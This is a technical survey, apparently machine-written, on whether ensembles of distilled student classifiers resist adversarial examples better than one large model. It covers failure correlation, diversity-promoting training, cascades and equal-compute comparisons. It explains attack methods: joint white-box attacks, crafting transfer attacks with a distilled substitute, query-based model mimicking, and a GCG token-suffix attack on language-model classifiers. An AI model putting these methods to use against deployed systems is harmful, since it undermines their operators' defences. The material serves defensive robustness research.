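| 21% | 11.4% | 21% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 40% |
| 48% | 47.0% | 48% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 60% |

If three students fail independently, a vote among them lowers the failure rate by at most 9.6 points compared with a single student. This maximum occurs when each student fails on about 21% of the images. If each fails on more than 50%, the vote does worse than a single student. The third row is close to the failure rate of the CGARD students in the previous section, which each fail on about 48% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack. A vote among three of them would lower that rate by one point even if their failures were independent.

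A larger gain would need students that fail together less often than they would by chance. If each of three students fails on 40% of the images, the vote can fail on 10% to 60% of them, depending on how the failures overlap. It fails least when usually only one student is wrong on an image, and most when every failure is shared by exactly two students. These figures treat all wrong answers as the same, but with ten classes, two fooled students may choose different wrong answers, and the defender can then reject the image.

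### Why an attack breaks independence

For a given image, let Vₖ be the set of all changes within the budget that fool student k. An attack on student k alone can succeed if Vₖ isn't empty, but an attack on a vote among three students needs a change that lies in at least two of the sets. Multiplying the students' failure rates doesn't show whether the sets overlap. If no two sets ever overlapped, the vote would be safe even if every student failed on every image when attacked alone. But even if each student is hard to fool, every change that fools one could fool all three.

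An attacker with the students' weights can attack them jointly, searching directly for changes that fool them all, so joint failures become much more common than chance would predict. A change made to fool one student may not fool another, even when other changes would fool both. This would explain why a joint attack beat the three detectors that He and colleagues tested, although examples made against one of them seldom fooled the other two.

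### How much averaging can add

The earlier linear calculation covered only students whose gradients point the same way or stand at right angles, but it extends to any angle. Suppose that two students favour the right class by the same margin m, and that a change δ reduces student k's margin by gₖ·δ, so that the smallest change that defeats student k has an L2 length of m/‖gₖ‖₂. If the two gradients have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is c, averaging raises the required change by the factor

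√( 2 / (1 + c) )

Orthogonal gradients (c = 0) give a factor of 1.41. At c = 0.5 the factor is 1.15, and at c = 0.9 it is 1.03. For K students with the same cosine between every pair, it becomes

√( K / (1 + (K − 1)c) )

With c = 0.5, three students give 1.22 and ten give 1.35, but adding more can never give more than 1.41. The part of the gradient that all students share therefore limits the benefit of adding students. Students that learn to reproduce the same teacher's outputs on the same images probably share much of their gradient.

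In L∞, the attacker can change every pixel by the full budget, so the smallest successful change is m/‖gₖ‖₁, where the L1 norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose an image has four pixels and two students have gradients (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so they rely on separate pixels. Their average gradient is (½, ½, ½, ½). Averaging raises the L2 change needed by a factor of 1.41, but the L∞ change needed stays the same because the L1 norm is 2 before and after. The attacker can change both students' pixels at once without changing any pixel by more.

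Now let the gradients be (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). They are also orthogonal, but their average is (1, 0, 1, 0), whose L1 norm is half that of either student's gradient, so the required L∞ change doubles. Under the usual CIFAR-10 L∞ budget of 8/255, the protection from averaging therefore depends more on whether the students' gradients have opposite signs at the same pixels than on the angle between the gradients.

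### What students share

Few experiments have directly measured whether adversarial examples transfer between two students of one teacher. Most test transfer between a student and its teacher, or between networks trained separately on labels.

Networks share many weaknesses even without a common teacher. In *n-ML*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2019) made adversarial images against several networks at once, each image aimed at a chosen wrong class, and tested them on other networks trained on the same data. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the other networks predicted the chosen class 98.57% of the time. The rate was 43.05% on MNIST and 20.17% on a set of traffic signs with 43 classes, so how much networks share weaknesses depends heavily on the task.

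Their networks also tended to misclassify the same unaltered images. If their errors were independent, five CIFAR-10 networks with an average accuracy of 92.93% would all be right on 69.3% of the images, but all five were right on 84.82%.

Distillation seems to add to this. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), images made to fool an ImageNet teacher fooled its distilled student more often than they fooled a student trained independently. Images made to fool a different network fooled both students about equally often, so distillation had passed on the teacher's particular weaknesses rather than making the student more fragile in general. Two students of that teacher would presumably both inherit those weaknesses, though the experiment only measured transfer from teacher to student, not between students.

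Adversarial distillation may even reduce diversity. In Lee and Chung's experiments, the best teachers were those that were also affected by adversarial examples made for their students. An ensemble needs examples made for one member not to affect the others. Two students that share many weak points with one teacher probably share many with each other, so the teachers that produce the best individual students may produce the least diverse ensembles.

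Naseem and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for ordinary distilled students. The table compares their average student with their ensemble, and also gives the rate at which a vote would fail if the three students failed independently. The CIFAR-10 students were trained at temperatures from 20 to 29, and the MNIST students at 2 to 11.

| Attack | Average student | Independent vote | Ensemble |
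|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 36.4% | 30.1% | 34.9% |
| BIM, CIFAR-10 | 41.8% | 37.8% | 40.5% |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 95.9% | 88.7% |
| PGD, MNIST | 27.1% | 18.1% | 16.0% |

On CIFAR-10 the ensemble behaved almost like a single student under all three attacks, as it would if the students failed on the same images. On MNIST it did slightly better than would be expected if the students failed independently. The comparison is loose, because the ensemble averages logits instead of voting and the attacker made new images to attack it. Gradient masking may also have distorted the FGSM and BIM results.

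A proper test would make images that fool one student, count how many also fool a second student of the same teacher, and repeat the count with two networks trained on labels alone. Jung and Song's score, 1 − p₂/p₁, would suit this test. If the students fail independently, the score is 1 − p₁, which is 0.6 when each student fails on 40% of the images. A lower score means the students fail together more often than they would by chance.

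Text classifiers appear to share fewer failures than image classifiers. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) collected texts that fooled one language classifier and measured the accuracy of two others on them. The texts fooled the other two moderately often, and more often when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another than when it was classifying film reviews. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work as showing that attacks transferred to two other classifiers with success rates of 84.9% and 90.2%. Since the original experiment measured accuracy, these figures are probably the classifiers' accuracies on the attack texts, which would mean the attacks transferred only about 15% and 10% of the time.

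### The weakest member

The linear case also shows what happens when one member is much weaker than the other. Suppose a robust student has a gradient of length 1 and a fragile one a gradient of length 10, the gradients are orthogonal, and both students have margin m. A change of length m fools the robust student, m/10 fools the fragile one, and about m/5 fools their average. Averaging therefore doubles the fragile student's resistance but gives the ensemble only a fifth of the robust student's.

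In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found a similar effect in language models that describe images. These models use a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into features. The researchers combined CLIP, a widely used encoder trained without attacks, with AdvXL-G, an encoder with large-scale adversarial training. The table shows caption quality, measured by agreement with human captions, before and after an attack at 8/255.

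| Encoders | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.49 | 8.36 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.40 | 75.58 |
| CLIP and AdvXL-G | 125.94 | 10.88 |
| AdvXL-H | 108.43 | 72.69 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.89 | 77.09 |

Adding CLIP to the robust encoder AdvXL-G removed nearly all of its robustness, even though attacks hardly transferred between the two. Images made to attack CLIP lowered AdvXL-G's score only to 109.75, and images made to attack AdvXL-G lowered CLIP's only to 113.79. The low transfer did not protect the pair, because an attacker with full access could concentrate on CLIP. Two robust encoders together did slightly better than the stronger one alone, by 1.5 points.

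Malik and colleagues conclude that the weakest encoder limits the group's robustness. This evidence applies to classifiers only by analogy, because both encoders feed one language model and there is no vote to let a sound encoder overrule a corrupted one. But adding a fragile student to a robust group carries a similar risk, especially if the group averages logits.

### Training the members apart

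Since members that train alike tend to fail alike, several methods add a term to the training loss that pushes them apart. With hᵢ for the probabilities of member i, h̄ for those of the ensemble and N for the number of members, most of these losses have the form

L = Σᵢ CE(y, hᵢ) + ω · Reg(h̄) + γ · Diversity(h₁, …, h_N)

where ω and γ set the weight of the last two terms. Deng and Mu, in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), describe several versions:

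- **ADP** (adaptive diversity promoting) works on the predictions. It rewards uncertainty in the ensemble's output and differences between the members' predictions.
- **GAL** (gradient alignment loss) penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions, as EI-MTD's penalty does.
- **TRS** (transferability reduced smooth) also penalises aligned gradients, but adds a penalty on their length to make each member smoother. On a sharply curved loss, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to where a multi-step attack will end up.
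- **DVERGE** trains each member to resist the attacks that exploit the other members' weaknesses.

GPMR (gradient phase and magnitude regularisation) is one of the three ensembles that E-SMAD was compared with. It controls both the angles between the members' gradients and the lengths of those gradients.

Deng and Mu tested ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They tried both averaging the members' probabilities and taking the highest one for each class.

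| Method | Clean, averaged | PGD, averaged | AutoAttack, averaged | AutoAttack, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 83.15% | 12.32% | 9.10% | 7.66% |
| ADP | 82.14% | 39.63% | 35.53% | 27.72% |
| GAL | 80.85% | 41.72% | 36.76% | 9.26% |
| DVERGE | 85.12% | 41.39% | 39.20% | 35.15% |

TRS and GAL both penalise aligned gradients, but their robust accuracies differ by a factor of four when the ensemble averages its members' outputs, so something other than the angle between gradients must explain most of the difference. Adversarial training is a likely candidate, since Deng and Mu set out to explain ensembles of adversarially trained classifiers. None of the four reaches the 48% robust accuracy of a single adversarially trained ResNet-18, although the comparison favours the ResNet-18, which has about five times as many parameters as eight ResNet-20s together.

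The last column shows how much an ensemble relies on some members to correct the errors of others. When the ensemble picks the class to which any member gives the highest probability, one confidently wrong member can overrule the other seven. GAL's accuracy then falls from 36.76% to 9.26%, so an attacker can evidently fool at least one of its members on most images. DVERGE loses only four points, which fits its aim of making each member resist attacks on the others. AutoAttack was not designed for ensembles, and MORA, which was, does more damage to members trained for diversity.

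Deng and Mu also propose iGAT, an addition to these methods that attacks the ensemble as a whole during training and divides the resulting images among the members. Each image goes most often to the member that already gives the true class the highest probability, about half the time in an ensemble of eight. A further term penalises the most confident mistake that any member makes when the ensemble is wrong. The method raised ADP's accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.53% to 40.36%, but DVERGE's only from 39.20% to 39.48%.

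Results depended on how the images were divided among the members. Under PGD, ADP with iGAT reached 46.25%, compared with 42.60% when the images went to random members and 41.31% when they went to the members that handled them worst. Training each member on what it already does fairly well seems to work better than training it to fix its worst failures.

### Members that fail in different ways

In n-ML, Sharif and colleagues trained each network to give a different wrong answer to the same adversarial image, rather than trying to prevent the networks from failing. Suppose that an attacker alters a picture of a horse so that ordinary networks classify it as a bird. One member of the ensemble is trained to classify the altered picture as a ship and another as a truck, while both still classify the original as a horse.

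Each member has its own random rearrangement d of the classes, which leaves no class in its place. If x̃ is an adversarial image aimed at class t, the member minimises

L = CE(y, f(x)) + λ · CE(d[t], f(x̃))

with λ = 2 and each term averaged over its own set of images. The rearrangements differ between members for every class, as far as the number of classes allows. An adversarial image should therefore split the vote. The system answers only if enough members agree and otherwise rejects the image as an attack.

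n-ML worked very well against adversarial images transferred from ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ensemble of nine members had a clean accuracy of 94.50%, and none of the attacks on a sample of 512 images succeeded. An adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.24%, and 14.02% of the attacks on it succeeded. But the attacker in this test did not know about the defence. In the white-box test, the attacker tried every wrong class in turn and looked for an image that enough members would assign to that class. n-ML had no clear advantage over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in this test.

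The members had learned their prescribed answers on images made to attack ordinary networks, and an attack on the members themselves probably produces different kinds of images. The defence worked better on traffic signs. With 18 members, accuracy on clean images was between 86.01% and 93.19%, depending on how many members had to agree, and white-box attacks succeeded at most 8.20% of the time. Sharif and colleagues attribute this to the 43 classes, which allow more rearrangements. With ten classes, at most nine members can all disagree with one another about every class, and the method cannot work with two classes because only one rearrangement exists.

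### Why diversity is hard to measure

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, proved that calculating the exact diversity of two networks under attack is NP-hard. No known algorithm can do this efficiently for all networks, so training methods have to approximate it. The paper treats the networks as linear within the budget and splits the ensemble's loss under attack into four parts: the members' average loss under attack, gradient diversity, prediction diversity and cross diversity. Gradient diversity, which GAL encourages, is therefore not enough to describe an ensemble.

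A simple case with squared error shows how such terms arise. Let fₖ be the probability that student k gives the true class, and sₖ the shift that the attack causes in it. The ensemble's squared error equals the students' average squared error minus the spread of their answers, which is

(1/K) Σₖ [ (fₖ − f̄)² + (sₖ − s̄)² + 2(fₖ − f̄)(sₖ − s̄) ]

The first term measures how much the students' predictions differed before the attack. The second measures how differently the attack changes those predictions, which depends on the students' gradients. The cross term is positive if the attack pushes the predictions further apart, and negative if it brings them closer together.

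Suppose two students give "cat" probabilities of 90% and 70%. If an attack lowers these by 40 and 20 percentage points, both students end at 50%. If it lowers them by 20 and 40 points, they end at 70% and 30%. The gradient term is 0.01 in both cases, but the total spread is zero in the first and 0.04 in the second. The second pair is more diverse but no safer, because its average is also 50%. Its members' average squared error is 0.04 higher (0.29 instead of 0.25), which exactly cancels the extra diversity. Training can therefore satisfy a loss term that rewards diversity by making one member worse.

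Guo and colleagues propose training ensemble members so that their predictions under attack are orthogonal, which is meant to improve both gradient diversity and cross diversity.

### When two networks beat one

Deng and Mu also proved a more favourable result. Under the theorem's assumptions, two networks combined make fewer errors, on average, than one network does on pairs of images that lie close together but belong to different classes. Such pairs are especially hard for adversarially trained networks because their outputs change slowly from one image to the next. The result holds whether the ensemble averages the members' probabilities or takes the highest.

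The main assumption is that the networks are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. With a probability of at least 42.5%, a network must classify one image of the pair correctly with a high score and misclassify the other with a lower score. This helps when the networks' outputs are averaged. If one network correctly gives cat 80% and the other mistakenly gives dog 60%, the average gives cat 60%, which is still correct. The theorem also requires the loss to have limited curvature, which adversarial training tends to produce, and it covers only two networks of a simple layered type.

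A strong attack can violate the main assumption. If the attacker raises the mistaken network's probability of dog from 60% to 95%, the average probability becomes 57.5% and the ensemble is wrong. The theorem compares errors on a fixed set of difficult images, whereas a white-box attacker chooses the change after studying both networks. The theorem supports the view that combining adversarially trained networks can help, but it does not establish how much robust accuracy an ensemble will keep against an attack on all its members.

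### Students as the attacker's substitutes

An attacker can also use distillation. Someone who can't see a target's weights often designs an image to fool several other networks at once, because an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool the target. This is slow when the networks are large. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) asked in *Teach Me to Trick* whether one small student could replace the group.

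One study distilled a ResNet-18 from two CIFAR-10 teachers, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, switching between the teachers every four epochs. It then used PGD to make 10,000 adversarial images against the student and tested them on a GoogLeNet that was not used in the training.

| Images made on | Success against GoogLeNet |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93% |
| DenseNet-161 | 91% |
| Both teachers | 96% |
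| The student | 95% |

The attack worked almost as well with the student as with both teachers together, and it took 33 seconds instead of 200. The student evidently shared enough of both teachers' weaknesses to replace them. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 5 made the adversarial images generated with the student transfer less well.

The high success rates are partly due to the large changes made to the images. The average change, measured as a root mean square, was about 25 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows no pixel to change by more than 8. The study was also small, with one target and two training runs per setting, and the target was neither a teacher nor another student. It shows that an attacker with few resources can prepare transfer attacks using a distilled model, but it does not show that two students of one teacher are fooled by the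 same inputs.

An attacker who can query the target can also distil it. In *Model Mimic Attack* (2024), the attacker repeatedly trains a student on the target's answers and looks for an adversarial example, close to the original image, that fools the student. The paper proves that after some finite number of rounds such an example will also fool the target. The proof assumes that the student can always learn the answers it is given, that the difference between student and target has a bounded gradient near the image, and that every round produces an adversarial example for the student.

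Because the gradient is bounded, the student and target cannot diverge much between nearby points. All the adversarial examples lie within a fixed distance of the original image, so in an infinite series some must come arbitrarily close to earlier ones. If the student has already learned the target's output at an earlier example, it must nearly agree with the target at a later one close by.

This theorem can also apply to an averaged ensemble, since the attacker needs only the ensemble's combined answers. Differences between the members would then help only to the extent that they made the combined function harder to imitate or its adversarial examples rarer. However, the theorem does not limit how many rounds the attack may take, so a service that restricts queries could still make it too slow to be practical.

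## What the group costs and delivers against one large model

A defender with the resources to train and run three small students can usually train and run one network larger than any of them instead. A fair comparison gives both options the same resources, but memory, computation, delay and training time have to be compared separately because a group can be low on one and high on another.

### Counting the cost

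Each member has its own weights, so the memory an ensemble needs grows linearly with the number of members, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out. The operations per image also add up across members, but the delay does so only if the members share a processor.

The WRN-34-10, the teacher in several of the distillation experiments above, has 46.2 million parameters. They take up about as much memory as four ResNet-18 students or twenty MobileNetV2 students.

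The number of operations gives a different answer. Nearly all the work in these networks happens in convolutions. A layer with 3 × 3 filters, c channels in and out, and a feature map h positions wide needs

9 · c² · h²

multiplications. In the first stage of a WRN-34-10, c is 160 and h is 32, so each such layer takes 236 million. Later stages double the channels and halve the width of the map, which leaves the product unchanged. The network has 27 of these layers and a few cheaper ones, about 6.7 billion multiplications in all. ResNet-18 starts with 64 channels, so its layers take at most 38 million each and the whole network about 0.56 billion. The same count for the usual CIFAR-10 version of MobileNetV2 gives about 0.09 billion.

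| Network | Parameters | Multiplications per image | Number that fit by parameters | Number that fit by operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 46.2 million | 6.7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 0.56 billion | 4 | 12 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 0.09 billion | 20 | about 70 |

The two counts for ResNet-18 differ because three quarters of its weights are in its last stage, where the feature map is only four positions wide. Those weights take up memory but account for only a quarter of the multiplications.

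A smaller model with a different architecture can save more memory than computation. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) compare a WRN-70-16 (267 million parameters, 38.8 billion operations) with the vision transformer ViT-B/2 (85 million parameters, 21.9 billion operations). Three of these transformers would fit in the WRN-70-16's memory, but even two would need more computation than it does. The transformer needs this much computation for its size because it cuts the image into 256 patches and applies nearly all its weights to each one.

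Based on operation counts for the same number of images and attack steps, adversarially training a WRN-34-10 takes about twelve times as much computation as training a ResNet-18. Training three ResNet-18 students with ARD therefore adds only about a quarter to the computation used to train the teacher. AdaAD also runs the teacher at every attack step, so each step takes thirteen times as much computation as one on the student alone, and training three students takes roughly three times as much as training the teacher. A defender who downloads a robust teacher does not have to train it, but still has to run it throughout the students' training.

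Splitting one large model into several small ones does not by itself save much training time. On the same cluster, Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 at 10.3 batches per second and ViT-L/2, which has 302 million parameters, at 3.2. Training three ViT-B/2 networks one after another would take about 92% as long as training one ViT-L/2, and together they have 84% of its parameters.

### Clean accuracy at equal computation

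The E-SMAD ensemble was 1.5 points more accurate than its teacher on unaltered images, but it used three times the computation. Studies have compared ordinary ensembles, whose members learn from labels, with single models that use the same amount of computation.

Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, trained copies of the same architecture from different random weights and took the geometric mean of their probabilities, which picks the same class as averaging logits. On CIFAR-10, eight narrow Wide ResNets matched the 95% accuracy of one network four times as wide while using about half the operations. On ImageNet they used EfficientNets, which are numbered from B0 upwards by size. Two B3 networks were more accurate than one B4 and needed fewer operations. At the small end, however, ensembles of B0 were much less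 efficient than a single B1.

Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, found the same pattern. Two B5 networks matched the accuracy of a B7 with 20.5 billion operations instead of 37 billion, but ensembles of MobileNetV2 needed more operations than a single MobileNetV2 of similar accuracy. They suggest that a large network's mistakes depend heavily on chance events in its training, and that averaging several networks cancels much of this variation. A small network's mistakes, on their account, come mostly from its limited capacity, so its copies make similar mistakes that averaging cannot remove. This counts against a defence made of small students, since small networks gain the least from averaging.

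Kondratyuk and colleagues also ran an automated search for ensemble members with different architectures. These mixed ensembles did no better than single models, and the best option was to copy the best single architecture. Variety of architecture therefore seems to matter less for clean accuracy than the quality of each member. It matters more against transfer attacks, as the results for EI-MTD's students on Raspberry Pis showed, so the best group for ordinary images may not be the best under attack.

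In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that one larger network could match an ensemble's gains in accuracy and in robustness to dataset shift. Dataset shift means that test images differ from the training images for reasons other than an attack.

Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, proved a version of this for random-feature models, which behave like networks that train only their last layer. The expected squared error of K averaged models is

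E = B² + V / K

V is the part of the error that varies with each model's random features, and B² is the part that averaging more models cannot remove. Adding members reduces the V term, but if the total number of features is fixed, it also makes each member smaller, which increases both B² and V. According to the theorem, the error then always rises with the number of members, K, if the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, is set to its best value for each K. The increase is slight when every member still has many more features than there are training examples, because the error then depends almost entirely on the total number of features. Ensembles also came close to their best error over a wider range of penalties, so splitting the model may help a defender who cannot tune it carefully.

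Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss reached a similar result with weaker assumptions about the features in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024). In their setting, an infinite ensemble of models large enough to fit all their training data makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model, and finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of parameters. Both theories concern regression on unaltered inputs. Real networks also learn their features, which Ruben and colleagues mention as a possible reason deep ensembles sometimes do better than the theorem allows.

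Recent work on language models is more favourable to groups, at least at large scale. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) considers a developer with plenty of computation but limited text. Its fitted curves suggest that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as the model grew, while the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would approach 3.34 as members were added. Three such models were enough to beat the single model's limit. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) shows more generally that, if loss falls with model size and data as standard scaling laws assume, an ensemble with more members outperforms one with fewer at the same total budget once that budget is large enough.

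The ensemble's advantage depends on which single models it is compared with. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), widening one model worked better than ensembling at low budgets but worse at high ones. When the single model could be up to sixteen times wider and the ensembles had at most 32 members, the widest single model won at high budgets too. Ensembles therefore overtake a single model, if at all, when that model can no longer make good use of extra parameters. A ResNet-18 or MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 is probably well short of that point, since larger networks still do better on the same data.

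A defender might save memory by letting the members share most of their weights, as in BatchEnsemble. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared this method with a full ensemble of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The full ensemble had the best accuracy, at 95.2%. Sharing weights removed most of the differences between BatchEnsemble's members, which hardly disagreed even on unfamiliar images.

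### Cascades and their worst case

A cascade saves computation without shrinking its members. It runs them one at a time, averages the logits so far, and stops once the highest probability reaches a threshold. The number of members it runs therefore ranges from one for easy images to all of them for the hardest.

Wang and colleagues built a cascade from one EfficientNet-B3 and three B5 networks that matched the accuracy of a B7. Only the B3 was needed for 67.3% of the ImageNet test images, and all four networks were needed for 5.5%. The B7 used 5.4 times as many operations as the cascade's average, and the average delay on one of Google's AI chips was 126.6 milliseconds for the B7 and 23.2 for the cascade. Cascades also improved on small single models, which plain ensembles had failed to do. A cascade was 1.4 points more accurate than a standard MobileNetV2 that used the same amount of computation.

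These savings are averages over ordinary images, but an attacker can choose images that make the cascade run every member. A gradient attack can do this by lowering the highest probability instead of raising the loss, so that the cascade never becomes confident enough to stop, though its answer may still be correct. The attacker can't add any more computation once every member runs. The table gives this worst case, in billions of operations, for cascades that match a B5 and a B6, and the last column shows how far an attacker could raise the average computation.

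| Model | Accuracy | Average | Worst case | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.3% | 10.3 | 10.3 | none |
| Cascade | 83.4% | 3.4 | 14.2 | 4.2 times |
| Cascade with a cost limit | 83.3% | 3.6 | 9.8 | 2.7 times |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 83.7% | 19.1 | 19.1 | none |
| Cascade | 83.7% | 4.1 | 25.9 | 6.3 times |
| Cascade with a cost limit | 83.7% | 4.2 | 15.0 | 3.6 times |

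Without a limit, a successful attack would make either cascade use more computation than the single network it replaced. Wang and colleagues designed the limited versions for applications with strict response times, but the limit also protects against attackers. It adds very little to the average computation, and even the worst case requires less than the single network. The defender still needs enough hardware for the worst case, which removes some of the saving.

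An attacker who wants wrong answers can instead exploit the stopping rule by altering an image so that the first member is confidently wrong and the cascade stops before the other members run. The attacker then needs to fool only one network, usually the smallest. Jung and Song's ensemble of pruned networks also stops early, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was almost the same with and without early stopping. But all its members had trained on adversarial examples, and AutoAttack does not target the stopping rule. A cascade that begins with a student that is easy to fool would be much more exposed.

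### Two networks trained as one

Grefenstette and colleagues still provide the most direct comparison of robust accuracy at equal size. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and used a budget of 8/255 for all attacks. They compared a pair of networks, each ten times the standard width, with a single network fifteen times the standard width, which they treat as roughly equal in size to the pair. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, so the single network had about 2.25 times the weights of one network in the pair, which makes it slightly larger than the two combined.

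They trained one pair as if it were a single model. For each batch, the procedure runs a seven-step attack on the pair's averaged probabilities and then updates both networks together. With pₖ(x) for the probabilities of network k, p̄(x) for the average and x̃ for the altered image, the update minimises

L = CE( y, p̄(x) ) + CE( y, p̄(x̃) )

A second pair had the same architecture, but each network trained adversarially on its own, and the two were averaged only at test time. The table shows accuracy after 500 attack steps.

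| Networks and training | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 16% | 4% |
| Two networks, ordinary training | 13% | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 46% | 44% |
| One wider network, adversarial training | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 49% | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one | 55% | 52% |

Averaging ordinary networks gave no protection once the attack had enough steps. After 20 steps of PGD, a pair of ordinary networks still classified 38% of the images correctly, compared with 9% for a single one. After 500 steps, the pair classified 2% correctly. The attacks on E-SMAD took ten steps, so some of its apparent robustness might disappear under a longer attack of the same kind.

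With adversarial training, doubling the size raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 47%, whether the extra weights went into one wider network or a second, separately trained one. Training the pair as one model added another five points with the same architecture and number of parameters. In this experiment, then, the group beat one large network of equal size only when its members trained together.

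A four-member ensemble shows how joint training affects its members. The attack increased the members' average loss, computed on their logits to prevent softmax from masking the gradient. Grefenstette and colleagues kept doubling the number of attack steps until accuracy stopped falling.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
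| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| All four, averaging probabilities | 87.6% | 49.7% |
| All four, averaging logits | 86.4% | 48.7% |

One member is wrong on half of the unaltered images, yet the group is right on nearly 88%. The loss explains how this can happen. Suppose three members give the true class 95% and the fourth gives it 5%. If the fourth member trained alone, the loss would push up its logit for the true class with a gradient of size

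1 − p₄ = 0.95

In joint training the size is

p₄(1 − p₄) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) = 0.0475 / 2.9 ≈ 0.016

When three of the four models already make the average right, training does almost nothing to correct the fourth, which can then specialise in other images. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that each model is more confident on the images it classifies robustly, which would give it more weight in the average on those images.

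Going from two members to four doubled the memory and computation but made little difference to robustness. Under 20 steps of PGD, both groups were about 52% to 53% accurate. The four-member group's clean accuracy was one or two points higher.

Students distilled separately resemble the separately trained pair, because each has its own loss, which doesn't depend on the others' errors. If the result carries over, a group of robust students should gain a few points over one student, roughly what a single student of the group's total size would gain. The additional five points would require a joint loss, for example one that matches the students' average output to the teacher's on images that attack the whole group. The defender could then no longer easily train and replace students separately. A jointly trained member may also be useless alone, which would rule out schemes such as EI-MTD that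 answer each request with a single student.

The analogy is limited because these networks learned from labels and were not small. A WRN-28-10, a standard network of the same width, has 36 million parameters, more than three times as many as ResNet-18. Joint training might help small students more, because they can divide up a task that none can learn alone, or less, because each has so little capacity. The success of Jung and Song's small pruned networks, which were trained together, favours the first possibility.

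### Size and robustness in text classifiers

Replacing one large network with several small ones would be a mistake if size alone made networks harder to fool. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of size on language models turned into classifiers. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks included recognising spam, judging film reviews and comparing the lengths of two words. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens (word fragments) to the end of a text and repeatedly swaps one out, using the gradient to find promising replacements.

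Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word lengths, size made no visible difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam.

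Chance also has a large effect on robustness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an account of an earlier stage of the project by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that using a nearby checkpoint of the same model, or a different random seed, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Comparing one large classifier with one small group therefore requires several training runs of each.

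Adversarial training of Pythia models up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models up to 7 billion made the trend clearer. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more computation for larger models that smaller ones reached that level with less computation overall.

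That last result supports using small models when the defender knows the attack in advance, but larger models had an advantage when the attack changed. After training against tokens placed at the end of the text, larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model performed well when the tokens came at the beginning. The type of training also matters. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that models trained against one kind of attack often remained weak against others, and that combining several kinds of adversarial training in one model could give stronger protection.

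Large models also take more computation to attack, because every attack step has to run the model. Howe and colleagues found that this did not make up for the attacker's advantage at any size they studied. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, sufficiently large models would take more computation to attack than to defend. Adding members to an ensemble also increases the computation needed for each attack step, but Howe and colleagues tested only single models, so it is unclear whether this would reduce the attacker's advantage too.

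### The best single models

A group of students also has to compete with the best single networks. RobustBench, the public collection from which Lee and Chung took their teachers, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed it in July 2026 and found that the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models listed for the 8/255 budget was a WRN-94-16, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Counting its layers as above gives about 366 million parameters, more than thirty times as many as ResNet-18.

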